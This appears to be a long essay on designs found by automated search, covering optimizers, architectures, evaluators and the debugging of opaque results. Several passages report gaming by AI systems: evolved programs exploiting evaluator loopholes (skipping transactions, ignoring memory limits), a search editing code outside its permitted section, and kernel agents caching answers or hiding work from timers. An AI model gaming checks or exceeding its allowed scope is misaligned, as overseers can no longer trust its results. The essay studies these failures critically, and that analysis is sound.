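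The evaluator also fixed the amount of training text, but not the training time. On the same hardware, the five final designs train 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and need 42% to 99% more memory. DeltaNet could train on about a fifth to a half more text in the time that one of these designs takes to train. An evaluator that limited training time, like the one in Karpathy's Autoresearch benchmark, might have ranked the designs differently. Either choice is reasonable, but a user who is short of time or memory should know which limit the search used.

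Xu and colleagues then compared the five designs on eight accuracy benchmarks that the search had used and six that it had not. The average gain over DeltaNet was 0.77 points on the first group and 0.29 on the second. They conclude that the gains are "not artifacts of overfitting to the exploration benchmarks".

The drop from 0.77 to 0.29 may look like evidence against them, but it is weaker than it seems. Mamba2, a model that people designed, gained 0.71 points over DeltaNet on the first group and lost 0.13 on the second. ASI-Arch had no part in designing Mamba2, so the second group may simply be harder to improve on. (Mamba2's designers could have had some of the same popular benchmarks in mind, however.)

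The evidence for a real gain on unseen tasks is also fairly weak. One of the six benchmarks, QA4MRE, appears to have only 120 questions, since all its scores are multiples of 1/120. DeltaNet answered 48 of them correctly. Two more correct answers would have raised its average over the six benchmarks by 0.28 points and removed almost all of the gain. The results are compatible with a modest real improvement, but some of the gain may be specific to the tasks used in the search.

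### Loopholes in the evaluator

Sometimes a design scores well by exploiting a mistake in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of verifier, their word for the evaluator, critical to what AlphaEvolve finds. Some verifiers drew it towards trivial solutions, and others had loopholes that it exploited. One type of loophole arose when the verifier replaced a condition on a whole range with checks at separate points. For example, suppose a function has to be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. Then

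f(x) = cos(20πx)

passes the test. It equals 1 at every one of those points and falls to −1 halfway between them.

Unlike luck, a loophole belongs to b(d), so repeating the test gives the same high score again. Oved and colleagues describe an extreme case from a task in which programs schedule database transactions. The score is

10⁶ / (1 + makespan)

where the makespan is the time needed to finish the work. The evaluator checked that no transaction in the schedule appeared twice, but not that all of them appeared. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction from each of three workloads and skipped the other 297. Its makespan was 46, which gives a score of 21,277, about four times any earlier result. OpenEvolve's best program quietly dropped about 45 transactions. Of the three winning programs, only the one from EvoX did all the work, and it came last.

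Only two of AdaEvolve's forty runs found the extreme version. Three runs picked at random from the forty would include at least one of those two about 15% of the time. A longer search is therefore more likely to find a good design, and also a flaw in the evaluator. Oved and colleagues regard finding the flaw as an advantage, since it could then be seen.

Similar things happen with components of AI systems. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has read so far in a KV cache, and an eviction policy decides which of them to discard when memory is short. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports that two of its evolved policies scored well by keeping everything, because the evaluator never checked the memory limit. In a second incident, the search changed code outside the section it was allowed to edit. Markers surrounded that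 section, but the standard prompt did not mention them and the software did not enforce them. Because the language model proposes changes and selection keeps the ones that score well, a search can exploit a loophole without any intention to cheat.

Programs for graphics chips are another common target, because they are usually scored on speed. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), some agents' programs computed the answer once, during the correctness check, and then returned the stored copy in the timed runs. Others moved work to where the timer didn't register it. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reports that SOL-ExecBench rejected 14.5% of its own agents' submissions as reward hacks, and that stricter evaluation cut the best model's speed-up on another benchmark, KernelBench, from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, which is slower than the code the model was meant to improve.

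*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that in an evolutionary search, a program with an inflated score can also be chosen as a parent so often that its trick spreads through the whole population. The paper's remedy is a second agent that reads each successful program and excludes any that exploit the evaluator. This should catch crude cases, such as a schedule with one transaction. But the second agent is also an evaluator, so it could have loopholes too.

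Xu and colleagues protect ASI-Arch against a loophole specific to language models. A network that can see the next token will predict it very well and learn nothing useful. They therefore discard any design whose training loss is more than 10% below the baseline. This rule is crude, because it would also discard a genuine breakthrough of that size. In the 340-million-weight round, they also test for the fault directly by changing later tokens and checking that the network's internal results for earlier tokens stay the same.

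A found design can also depend on the physical equipment used to test it. In the usual example, the engineer Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reprogrammable chip in the 1990s to tell two tones apart. As engineers generally tell the story, the circuit relied on physical quirks of that chip and did not work as well elsewhere. The score would not have revealed this, since every candidate ran on the same chip.

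### Knowing the rules and knowing their consequences

One could reply that people already know what a found design depends on, because they wrote the search space and the evaluator. This is nearly true for the digit network, with its 240 designs and simple accuracy score. Even in a large search, people know what they specified.

But someone can know a rule without knowing which designs it favours. The check on the transaction schedules was simple and earlier researchers had used the benchmark, yet the gap still mattered when Oved and colleagues ran their searches. Extra safeguards help but do not solve the problem. In *Progress over Points* (2025), a language model rewrote a program that trains a small network to a required loss as fast as possible. The evaluator overrode any change to the training data, the test data or the length of the test texts. The best program took 172.68 seconds,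 compared with the existing record of 175.2, apparently through a legitimate change in number formats. Other programs in the same project still gamed the score by altering core scientific logic that those protections did not cover.

People also wrote only part of the search space A and the evaluator E. In ASI-Arch, a language model's judgment makes up a third of each design's fitness score, and another model's weights affect which designs the search is likely to try. Publishing every prompt would not let people read how either model produces its outputs.

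Finally, someone who knows the evaluator knows the test conditions, but not which of them matter. ASI-Arch trained all its small networks on passages of 2,048 tokens, in batches of 256, with a peak learning rate of 0.0003. An engineer who plans to use the winning design with much longer texts can see that nobody tested that case, but not how the design would perform.

The list is still useful because each entry suggests an experiment, but it can only include things that somebody thought of. One line of code can check that a schedule contains all 100 transactions, and anyone who has seen the program that skips 99 of them would know to add that check.

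## Debugging a design that nobody reasoned out

A training run can fail without producing an error message. The loss may stall or jump even though every line of code runs correctly, and an engineer then has to work out from the loss curve what to change.

An untrained digit network should give each of the ten digits a probability of about 1/10, so its cross-entropy loss should begin near ln 10 ≈ 2.30. If the loss begins at 9, the starting weights are probably too large. If it begins at 2.30 and stays there, the engineer can check whether each part works. One well-known failure occurs when the input to a max(0, ·) operation is negative for every picture, so its output is always zero and the weights that feed it stop changing. If yesterday's version trained properly, she can also check what has changed since.

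She relies on knowing how the run should behave, what each part is for, under what conditions parts fail, and how the design has changed. A search that saves its lineage records the changes. The rest normally comes from the design rationale or from long experience with the design.

### A loss spike with a familiar optimizer

Suppose a company is training a language model with Adam, an optimizer that Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014. After 40,000 steps, the loss jumps from 2.4 to 5.1. (The case is invented, but sudden spikes are a familiar problem in large runs.) Adam keeps two running averages for each weight w, where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to w:

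m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

w ← w − η · m / √v

The formula here omits a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v is meant to keep each weight's step to about η or less, whether its derivatives are large or small. This works because √v is roughly the usual size of the derivative. The engineer can therefore check that m/√v is rarely far above 1.

The log shows that for weights belonging to a few rare tokens, the ratio was between 3 and 6.5 in the ten steps before the jump. Since she knows what v is for, she can work out how this happened. The average covers roughly the last thousand steps. If a token doesn't appear for several thousand steps, its derivatives are zero and v fades to almost nothing. When the token returns with a derivative G, m immediately becomes 0.1G but v only 0.001G², so

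m / √v = 0.1 / √0.001 ≈ 3.2

If the derivative stays at G, the ratio reaches 6.5 by the tenth step, and the weight has moved a total of 55η by then. She looks at the data and finds that a badly shuffled file produced ten batches in a row full of chess games, after thousands of steps without any chess notation.

The diagnosis suggests shortening v's memory by replacing 0.999 with 0.95 (and 0.001 with 0.05). The ratio m/√v then stays close to 1 or below it, and the same ten steps move the weight about 8η. Many published recipes for large language models already use 0.95, so the change carries little risk. To test the diagnosis, she restarts the run from a checkpoint, a copy of its state saved just before the spike, once with each value. If only the old value produces the spike, she has good evidence for her explanation. If m/√v had looked normal, she would have checked for other causes, such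 as a corrupted batch or a number too large for its format.

### The same spike with an optimizer from a search

Now suppose the company's optimizer came out of a search. This rule is also invented. It keeps m as before but replaces v with a different average:

a ← 0.97a + 0.03|g − m|

w ← w − η · m / (a + 0.02|m|)

It beat Adam in small runs, and nobody knows why. The same chess games arrive and the loss jumps again.

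The rule is about as short as Adam's, and the engineer can learn a good deal from it with some arithmetic. If a weight's derivatives are pure noise, the weight moves by about 0.25η in a typical step. If they stay constant for a long time, g − m shrinks towards zero and the step approaches η/0.02 = 50η. For the chess tokens, the step is about 3.5η to 4η.

The diagnosis stalls here. A ratio of 6 stood out in Adam because Adam's division is meant to keep the ratio near 1. But in this run, thousands of weights have taken steps of 10η or 20η since the first day without harm, so a step of 4η looks unremarkable. Nobody can tell the engineer how large the steps should be, because nobody designed the rule to produce steps of a particular size. Large steps in steady directions may be the reason the rule beat Adam, or a side effect that did no damage in short runs.

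She can still find the bad file by replaying the run without those batches. That gets the run going again, but the next unusual file could cause another spike. She could make the rule itself safer by raising its 0.02 to 0.2, which would limit steps to 5η. With Adam, she had reason to expect the fix to do little harm, but here it might remove the rule's whole advantage. To find out, she would have to train with the changed rule from the start and compare.

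Part of this difference comes from Adam's long record of use. An optimizer that a person invented last month would lack that record too, but its inventor could at least say what the division was supposed to achieve, and an engineer could check whether it still did.

### Two parts that help only together

When nobody can explain a part, engineers can try to recover its role through ablation. Suppose a found training recipe has two unfamiliar parts, A and B, and a model trained with each combination gets these scores:

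| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| With A | 50.0 | 51.0 |

Removing A from the full recipe makes it 1.0 worse, and so does removing B. The two losses add up to 2.0, although the full recipe is only 1.0 better than the plain one. An engineer who instead adds each part separately to the plain recipe gets the impression that both are useless.

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way of dividing a joint gain. Each part's share is the amount the score rises when that part is added, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added. If A and B raise the score by 1.0 together but by 0 alone, whichever is added first contributes 0 and the other contributes 1.0. Each part therefore gets 0.5, and the shares add up to the true gain.

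But 0.5 doesn't match any change the engineer could make. She would lose 1.0 by deleting A, and would gain nothing by copying A alone into another recipe. The Shapley split can also hide whether she can safely delete a part. If either part alone gave 51.0 and the two together also gave 51.0, the shares would again be 0.5 each, yet she could safely delete one of the parts. The four scores are more useful than the split for debugging.

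Calculating the exact Shapley share of even one part requires the scores of all possible combinations, so a recipe with ten parts would again need 1,024 runs. Testing only the plain recipe, each part alone and every pair would take 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 runs. This would find any two parts that help only together, but would miss three parts that help only when all three are present.

Noise makes even one pair expensive. The extra gain from combining A and B is

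51.0 − 50.0 − 50.0 + 50.0 = 1.0

If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, the error in this sum of four scores has a standard deviation of 0.6, so a gain of 1.0 could easily be luck. Averaging four runs of each recipe halves the error, but testing one pair then takes 16 runs.

Some searches do ablations as they go. Nikitin, Pinchuk and colleagues (2023), in *Integration of Evolutionary Automated Machine Learning with Structural Sensitivity Analysis*, describe EVOSA, which evolves pipelines made of data-processing steps and models. It deletes each part in turn and computes

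Sᵢ = 1 − Q / Qᵢ

where Q is the quality of the whole pipeline and Qᵢ its quality without part i. With the scores in the table, both parts get 1 − 51.0/50.0 = −0.02, which correctly warns against deleting either. If the parts can replace each other, both get zero and look dispensable, although only one of them is. A search that deletes one part and then recomputes the scores avoids that mistake. EVOSA also assesses connections and groups of parts, so it may notice some pairs that work together.

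### Finding the change that introduced a fault

A search can also leave a complete chain of working versions, which human designers seldom have. Suppose the search reached its final optimizer from Adam with 0.95 through 64 changes, made one at a time, and the final version spikes on the chess games while the starting point does not. The engineer tests version 32. If it spikes, she looks for the fault among the first 32 changes, and otherwise among the last 32. Each test halves the number of changes that could be at fault, so six tests leave only one.

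Programmers call this bisection and often use it on the history of their code. For a training fault, every test is a training run, so the method is practical only if she can reproduce the spike quickly, perhaps by training a small network for a few thousand ordinary steps and then feeding it chess games. At 20 minutes a run, six tests would take two hours.

Suppose the spikes come from change 41, which replaced the divisor a + 0.01 with a + 0.02|m|. The engineer can now compare two rules that differ in one term, only one of which causes spikes. With the fixed 0.01, a weight whose derivatives are around 0.001 never moves by more than about a tenth of η per step. So the constant was limiting the steps of weights with small derivatives, such as those for rare tokens, and change 41 removed that limit. A human designer might have written down a reason like this, but nobody had it in mind when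 the search made the change. The lineage also includes the scores before and after the change, which give her a rough idea of what she would lose by undoing it.

Bisection isn't always this simple. If a faulty rule spikes in only 60% of runs, a single run has a 40% chance of missing the fault. Running each version five times reduces that chance to about 1%, but raises the total to 30 runs. The spike might also occur only when changes 12 and 41 are both present, in which case bisection would find only change 41. And a language model that rewrites whole programs may alter 80 lines in one step, so after finding the right step, one would still have to work out which of those lines caused the spike.

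Human teams also keep histories of their code, but they do much of the design work before they commit anything. Someone may reject five formulas on paper and commit only the sixth. A human-designed optimizer therefore often comes with better reasons for its design than one found by search, but a less complete record of the versions that came before it.

### Tools that show what a search tried

Bisection follows a single line of descent, but a search may have tested thousands of other designs, and researchers have built tools for looking through them. In *ATMSeer*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2019) complained that when automated machine learning gives a poor result, users who can't see what it did can only increase the search budget. Their tool shows which types of model a search has tried and how well each did, and lets users zoom in on the options and numerical settings within each type.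 A user might see, for example, that a promising type of model got only three trials. Users can also pause the search, change its search space and continue. The tool isn't designed to explain the search's decisions.

*Visual Analysis of Neural Architecture Spaces for Summarizing Design Principles* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents ArchExplorer, which groups network architectures by how many edits it takes to turn one into another, weighting some edits more than others. One of the experts who helped develop it said that comparing an architecture with its neighbours is much like an ablation study. If the search has already trained the neighbours, the comparison needs no new training runs.

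Another of these experts had investigated whether Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, do better with layer normalization (a step that rescales a layer's numbers) before or after the attention step. The expert built pairs of networks of various widths and depths, with the two networks in each pair differing only in where normalization occurred, and found that normalizing before attention was better overall for classification. Repeating the comparison at different sizes is more informative than comparing a single pair, because it also tests whether the advantage depends on size.

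For *Whither AutoML?* (2021), Xin, Wu and colleagues interviewed 16 users of automated machine learning between October 2019 and March 2020, before language models took over much of this work. Users who could inspect the search history said they had learned about new modelling techniques, network architectures, or how much computing power different models need. A product manager at a large retailer valued the record because data scientists often change jobs and could leave it for their successors.

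One participant, a data scientist at a small healthcare company, had chosen a tool specifically to learn from it. The tool produced a model with 94% accuracy, but the model was far less accurate when the team tried it themselves. They spent a couple of hours trying to look inside it and found its structure extremely hard to use. The gap could have come from the data preparation, the test set or the export, and they had no good way to tell which. The participant eventually gave up on automated machine learning and went back to building models by hand.

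Six participants reported switching to fully manual work for critical projects, where they had to justify their choice of model. Three of the six had learned something from a search history. People can evidently learn a technique from a history without becoming confident enough to defend the model the search produced. The study had 16 volunteers, most of them recruited through personal connections or mailing lists, so it can't show how common this is.

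### Keeping the skill to debug

These users could fall back on manual work because they knew how to do it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people still acquire such skills when an AI assistant helps them. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and debugging.

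The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points (the paper gives 17%). That is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time if the assistant had no effect. The assistant did not make people significantly faster on average. In an earlier pilot with 20 participants, the drop in quiz scores was even larger, but the assistant did speed people up.

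The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant got more practice solving errors. The median was three errors each for people without the assistant and one for people with it, and some of the errors forced people to understand how Trio works. The explanation is plausible, but Shen and Tamkin did not preregister the comparison of question types, and the experiment did not vary the number of errors directly.

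How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four participants who kept asking it to check or repair their code averaged 24% on the quiz and took 31 minutes. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65%, close to the average without AI. These groups are tiny, and since people chose their own approach, better programmers may have been more likely to ask conceptual questions. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar limitation. In its logic puzzle study, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't.

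None of this directly measures how well engineers can debug a found optimizer. Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz straight after a coding task of at most 35 minutes, and it covered a documented library that people had designed. They expect agents that do the whole task to reduce learning further. That is reasonable, but their study didn't test it. If they are right, automating design would leave engineers with fewer design reasons to work from and less practice at finding faults without them. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

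### Faults without a line number

Faults in trained weights are harder to locate than faults in a design, even for a skilled programmer. Suppose the digit network keeps reading 4s as 9s. Training also leaves a lineage if someone saves checkpoints, and an engineer could bisect them to find roughly when the mistakes began. But neighbouring checkpoints can differ in all 25,450 weights, so she can't trace the fault to a single changed line of code. At most, she might find a batch with many mislabelled pictures.

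Ablation is much faster on weights than on a design, because setting a weight to zero requires only another test, not new training. At a tenth of a second per test, she could try every weight in the digit network in about 42 minutes. Testing all 324 million pairs would take about a year, and a language model has billions of weights. The results would probably also be hard to use, because a fault can be spread over many weights that also help the network read other digits. If she changed those weights by hand to fix the 4s, the network might start misreading 7s.

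She could restore one term in the searched optimizer and know that every other line of the rule was unchanged, though she might need a long training run to see the effect. She could see the effect of changing the digit network almost at once, but she has no good way to choose which weights to change, so she would usually retrain it instead.

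## The argument that short, readable designs need no explained search

An engineer can restore one term in an optimizer found by search because the whole rule fits on a few lines. This suggests a reply to the worry about opaque design processes, which is that a short, readable design needs no explanation of the search that found it. Google DeepMind (2025) came close to making this argument when it announced a rule that AlphaEvolve had found for assigning work to machines in Google's data centres. Google had used the rule for over a year, and it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind credited the rule's human-readable code with "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment".

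The full reply goes further:

1. The designs that searches find are short.
2. People can inspect anything short.
3. Inspection and testing give people all the understanding they need, so it doesn't matter how the search arrived at the design.

If all this is true, a company loses little by handing design over to a search. Its engineers can read the result as they would read a colleague's code, test it, and ignore the thousands of candidates that came before it.

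### How short found designs are

A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. The code for an optimizer may take up only two kilobytes, or about 40 lines of 50 characters, which makes the weights 70 million times larger. At 3,000 characters a page, the weights would fill about 47 million pages, while the code would fit on one.

The programs found by search have become longer, though. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that FunSearch evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines, while the AlphaEvolve system evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines. A program of 500 lines is still more than five million times smaller than the weights, so the comparison still holds. But an engineer can read 15 lines in a few minutes, while studying 500 lines that affect one another may take days.

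Programs grow modestly during a single search. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, with 100 steps per run. On mathematical tasks, the best program at the end typically had 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program and 1.70 times as many numerical constants. On programming-contest tasks, which began with long programs, the length hardly changed.

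The constants are the easiest part of a program to read and often the hardest to explain. A reader can see that a program multiplies something by 0.4602 without knowing why the number isn't 0.5. Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from the middle of mathematical runs and let a standard tuning method adjust only their constants, with 24 evaluations for each program. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best score of the entire run, which suggests that much of the later work in those searches was finding better constants.

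### What people did to make Lion readable

Lion, an optimizer that Google researchers found by program evolution, is probably the best example for the reply. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for programs partly because programs are easier to analyse and transfer to new tasks than neural networks. The search started from AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. Random mutations then inserted, deleted or altered one line at a time.

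By the end of a search, about 70% of the lines in a typical program had no effect on its output, and software could delete them automatically. For the program that became Lion, this left roughly the following, where v is a second stored number per weight and "clip" limits g to a range:

g ← arcsin(clip(g))

m ← 0.101g + 0.899v

v ← −0.109g + 1.109m

u = m / √(m²) + 0.4602w

w ← w − 0.0002 · η · u

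m ← cosh(u)

Inspection works very well here. The last line has no effect, because the second line overwrites m at the next step before anything uses it. The expression m / √(m²) is a roundabout way of taking the sign of m, since 3/√9 = 1 and −3/√9 = −1. Substituting the second line into the third gives v ← 0.003g + 0.997v, which is an ordinary running average. None of this requires a training run, but Chen and colleagues needed experiments to learn that they could delete arcsin and clip without any drop in quality.

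They also rounded the constants 0.899 and 1.109 to about 0.9 and 1.1, which combine to 0.99 instead of 0.997. An average that keeps 0.997 of its old value at each step covers roughly the last 330 steps, while one that keeps 0.99 covers about 100, so the length of Lion's memory is partly a human choice. People made the short rule that engineers read today from the search's output, and the output of other searches may not get the same care.

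### Working one step by hand

With its default constants, the finished rule is:

c = 0.9m + 0.1g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here λ sets the strength of the weight decay. Suppose w = 0.5, m = 0.02, g = −0.10, η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. Then c = 0.018 − 0.010 = 0.008, which is positive, so the sign is 1. The weight becomes

0.5 − 0.0001 × (1 + 0.05) = 0.499895

and m becomes 0.0198 − 0.001 = 0.0188. The latest derivative on its own would have moved the weight up, but the running average outvoted it. If g had been −0.20, c would have been −0.002 and the weight would have risen. In general, the latest derivative overrules the average only if it points the other way and is more than nine times as large.

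A reader can see from this that, apart from weight decay, every step has size η, however large the derivative. When the chess games returned, a weight under Adam moved 55η in ten steps, whereas under Lion it would have moved at most about 10η. The reader can also see that Lion saves memory, because it stores one extra number per weight where Adam stores two.

The rule has a less welcome effect on rare tokens. While a token is absent, g is zero for the weights that only that token uses. The average m shrinks by 1% a step but keeps its sign, so Lion keeps moving those weights by a full η each step in the old direction, possibly for thousands of steps. Under Adam, they would almost stop within a few dozen steps. Lion's learning rate is usually about a tenth of Adam's, which offsets only part of the difference. A reader could notice this from the rule without running anything, but only an experiment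 would show whether it does harm.

Lion also can't take a small step, so a weight that is 0.3η from its best value will overshoot it. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a survey of update rules, confirms that the sign operation can cause convergence problems in some models. It describes a later variant, RLion, that deals with this by replacing the abrupt sign with a smooth arctangent curve. People found and repaired this weakness without knowing anything about the search that produced Lion.

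Inspection is easier still when readers recognise parts of the design. Sign-based optimizers existed long before Lion, so specialists could consult earlier research on them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an AlphaEvolve search through about 2,500 designs for probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal numbers as input. Both programs the team selected contained something like MultiMax, a mechanism the team already knew, so its understanding of MultiMax applied at least in part to the new programs.

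### What the rule leaves open

Readers can't tell from any of this when Lion trains a network better than AdamW. Chen and colleagues had to find that out by training networks, and the answer depended on the task. On the image classifier ViT-B/16, AdamW did best with batches of 256 pictures and Lion with batches of 4,096. With batches of about 32,000, the classifier's accuracy was 77.9% with Lion and 75.4% with AdamW. Lion probably has no advantage with batches below 64. For language models with up to 7.5 billion weights, Lion made no difference to perplexity, although the models trained with it did slightly better on benchmark tasks.

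Small changes to the rule have effects that are hard to foresee. Lion uses 0.9 to compute the step and 0.99 to update the average. Chen and colleagues also tried two simpler versions that look just as sensible, each using a single constant for both. A smaller image classifier, ViT-S/16, reached 79.46% with Lion and 78.89% with AdamW, but only about 78.2% with either simpler version.

PowerSign and AddSign, two optimizers found earlier by automated search, are also short formulas. AddSign doubles a derivative that has the same sign as its running average and ignores it otherwise. Both reached about 77.4% in the same comparison, clearly worse than AdamW. Chen and colleagues remark that optimizers found by search have often failed to carry over to realistic tasks, and this happened with PowerSign and AddSign even though their formulas are readable.

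The one-line formula from population biology was hard to predict, although it is much simpler than Lion's rule. Another short rule is even harder to predict. It halves a whole number if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 26, the sequence reaches 1 after 10 steps, but starting from 27, it climbs to 9,232 and takes 111 steps. Computers have checked every starting number up to more than 10²⁰ and always reached 1, but mathematicians have not proved, after decades of work, that every number does. Most short programs are easier to predict than this one, and optimizers may be among them.

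Lion's result also depends on more than the three lines. At every step, the gradient g depends on the network, its current weights and the batch of data. To work out in advance whether Lion will beat AdamW, a reader would have to predict the gradients in both training runs, and the weights and data that determine them take up gigabytes.

The same is true of architectures, whose descriptions can be even shorter. Carmichael, Moon and Jacobs (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Models Through Multi-Objective NAS*, searched NAS-Bench-201, a space where six whole numbers describe a design. Each number stands for one of five operations on a connection, so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible codes. The team wanted accurate networks that also keep different classes of image well apart internally, which might make them easier for people to understand. Nobody can read that property off the six numbers, so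 the team trained each candidate and measured it.

Readers can sometimes understand each part of a rule found by search and still only guess why it is there. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) presents a rule that combines Lion's signs with Adam's averages. Its two constants are 0.855 and 0.936, so its averages cover about 7 and 16 steps, compared with 10 and 1,000 in Adam. The paper suggests that short averages may suit the 500-step runs used in the search, and that longer runs need investigation. This guess is sensible, because an average over 1,000 steps would hardly have time to settle in 500, but it depends on knowing how the search tested its candidates. A reader who had only the rule might think 0.936 was a general improvement on Adam.

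### A program of a few hundred lines

Novikov and colleagues print the changes AlphaEvolve made to a program that looks for faster ways to multiply matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). The changes took 15 mutations, add about 150 lines, and raise the number of adjustable settings from two to 13. The code has clear names and comments throughout, and a good programmer could explain what any single line does.

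The comments are less dependable than the code. One of them, "Increase scale slightly for better exploration", refers to the spread of the program's random starting numbers, but the code below it multiplies that spread by 0.2, which is a large decrease. Perhaps an earlier version multiplied it by 0.1 and a mutation raised the factor to 0.2. If so, the comment was accurate when the language model wrote it, but it makes sense only to someone who can see the earlier version.

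Another added step replaces some of the program's numbers with random noise, and a code comment gives its purpose as exploration. However, the program computes its main error from a matrix product calculated before this step with the original numbers, so the noise affects only two penalty terms, one for numbers that are not multiples of one half and another for large numbers. In effect, the step exempts a few randomly chosen numbers from the penalties each time. This might help, or it might be a spandrel, a by-product with no useful function.

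A careful reader can find both problems, which supports the reply. But finding them took line-by-line reading that few people would do for a program that already scores well, and that reading still doesn't show whether the noise is useful. An ablation would show this, and here it wouldn't take much time or compute.

### Discovery and justification

The claim that the search doesn't matter has support from philosophy. Philosophers of science distinguish the context of discovery, in which someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, in which people examine the grounds for accepting it. Chemists can accept an idea that came from a dream if experiments later support it. The philosopher Eamon Duede applies this distinction to neural networks. He argues that their opacity is a problem when scientists treat a network's outputs as findings, but not when they use the outputs only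 as hints about where to look.

One of his two cases comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between a knot's geometry and an algebraic quantity called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and concluded from its accuracy of about 78% that a connection probably existed. They found that three measurements contributed most to the predictions and based a conjecture on them. After finding counterexamples, they corrected the conjecture and proved it. The proof doesn't mention the network, so nobody has to understand the network to accept the theorem.

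In the other case, a neural network predicted where earthquake aftershocks occur better than the existing theory did. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the network scored 0.85 and the theory scored 0.583. Geophysicists compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found that three of them, which the theory had not used, accounted for nearly all the variation in the predictions. They could then defend a revised theory by its physics and its fit to the data. Duede points out that it doesn't matter whether the network represents any of these quantities internally.

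In both cases, the scientists could have deleted the network once they had their idea. A search seems to have the same role in design, since engineers keep the optimizer and can throw away the search. Pelleriti and colleagues provide some further support for ignoring the search. They took the prompts behind 36 improvements and gave each to a language model ten more times. The replies were nearly always working programs but almost never the original program, and they typically achieved about three-quarters of its score. Many details of a found program may therefore have no better explanation than chance, and studying the search would not reveal one.

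But the parallel with Duede's cases holds only if engineers justify the design without relying on the search. A company that adopts a training recipe because it ranked first in a search is treating the search's output as a finding, and Duede considers opacity a problem when outputs are used this way. Whether engineers can justify a design separately depends on what people can check.

### Checks that cover every case

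Multiplying two complex numbers, a + bi and c + di, normally takes four multiplications of ordinary numbers: ac, bd, ad and bc. Three are enough:

k₁ = c(a + b)

k₂ = a(d − c)

k₃ = b(c + d)

The real part of the answer is k₁ − k₃ and the imaginary part is k₁ + k₂. Expanding the brackets gives ac − bd and ad + bc, which is correct for all numbers. A reader who has done this has no reason to ask who found the trick, how many other tricks they tried, or whether they were lucky.

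AlphaEvolve's best-known result, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, is of this kind. The best general method had needed 49 for 56 years. Multiplying an entry from one matrix by an entry from the other gives 256 possible products, and each of the 16 entries in the answer must contain the right ones and no others. A computer can therefore confirm the method by checking 16 × 256 = 4,096 coefficients. The evaluator rounded the numbers in each candidate to whole or half numbers so that a small numerical error could not make an incorrect method look correct.

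This check is complete because it covers every possible input. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* sets the same standard for mathematics found with AI, requiring either a proof that a computer can confirm or an expert's certification that the result is correct. Some engineering designs can also be checked completely. Google DeepMind (2026) quoted its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on an AlphaEvolve circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into its next generation of AI chips. If a circuit takes two 8-bit numbers, it has 65,536 possible inputs, and engineers can compare its output with the correct one for each. If every output matches, a counterintuitive layout is no reason to doubt that the circuit computes the right function.

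Even a complete check covers only one claim. Checking all 4,096 coefficients proves that 48 multiplications are enough, but it doesn't show that the method is faster on a real chip, where additions and moving data also take time.

### Checks that cover some cases

No such check exists for an optimizer or an architecture. The claim that Lion is better than AdamW is about training runs, which can vary endlessly in network, dataset and length. People can test some of these runs, but often not the one they care about most, which may be larger than any before it. Chen and colleagues scored candidates on runs that took up to 20 minutes on one chip, but they wanted an optimizer for runs that could be more than 10,000 times larger and take days on 512 faster chips.

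The researchers knew that good results on small runs might not carry over, so they tested promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger. In 50 searches, they tracked how programs that kept improving on the small runs performed on a larger task. In about half, performance on the larger task began to decline early, though the programs were no harder to read at that point than before.

Mathematical searches can also have partial checks. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes an AlphaEvolve search for a function that measures progress in repairing the singular points of a geometric shape, such as sharp corners. The evaluator simulates the repairs on a finite list of examples, so a function that passes on all of them could still fail on another. The paper acknowledges that such a function has to be interpreted together with the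 test set and the scoring rules.

When tests check a design only partially, its history matters, because a high score is weaker evidence if the design was just the luckiest of thousands. New tests solve much of this problem. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored contest programs on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems. On one problem, one system's program gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests. Another system's program lost 1,610, although its public score had gone up.

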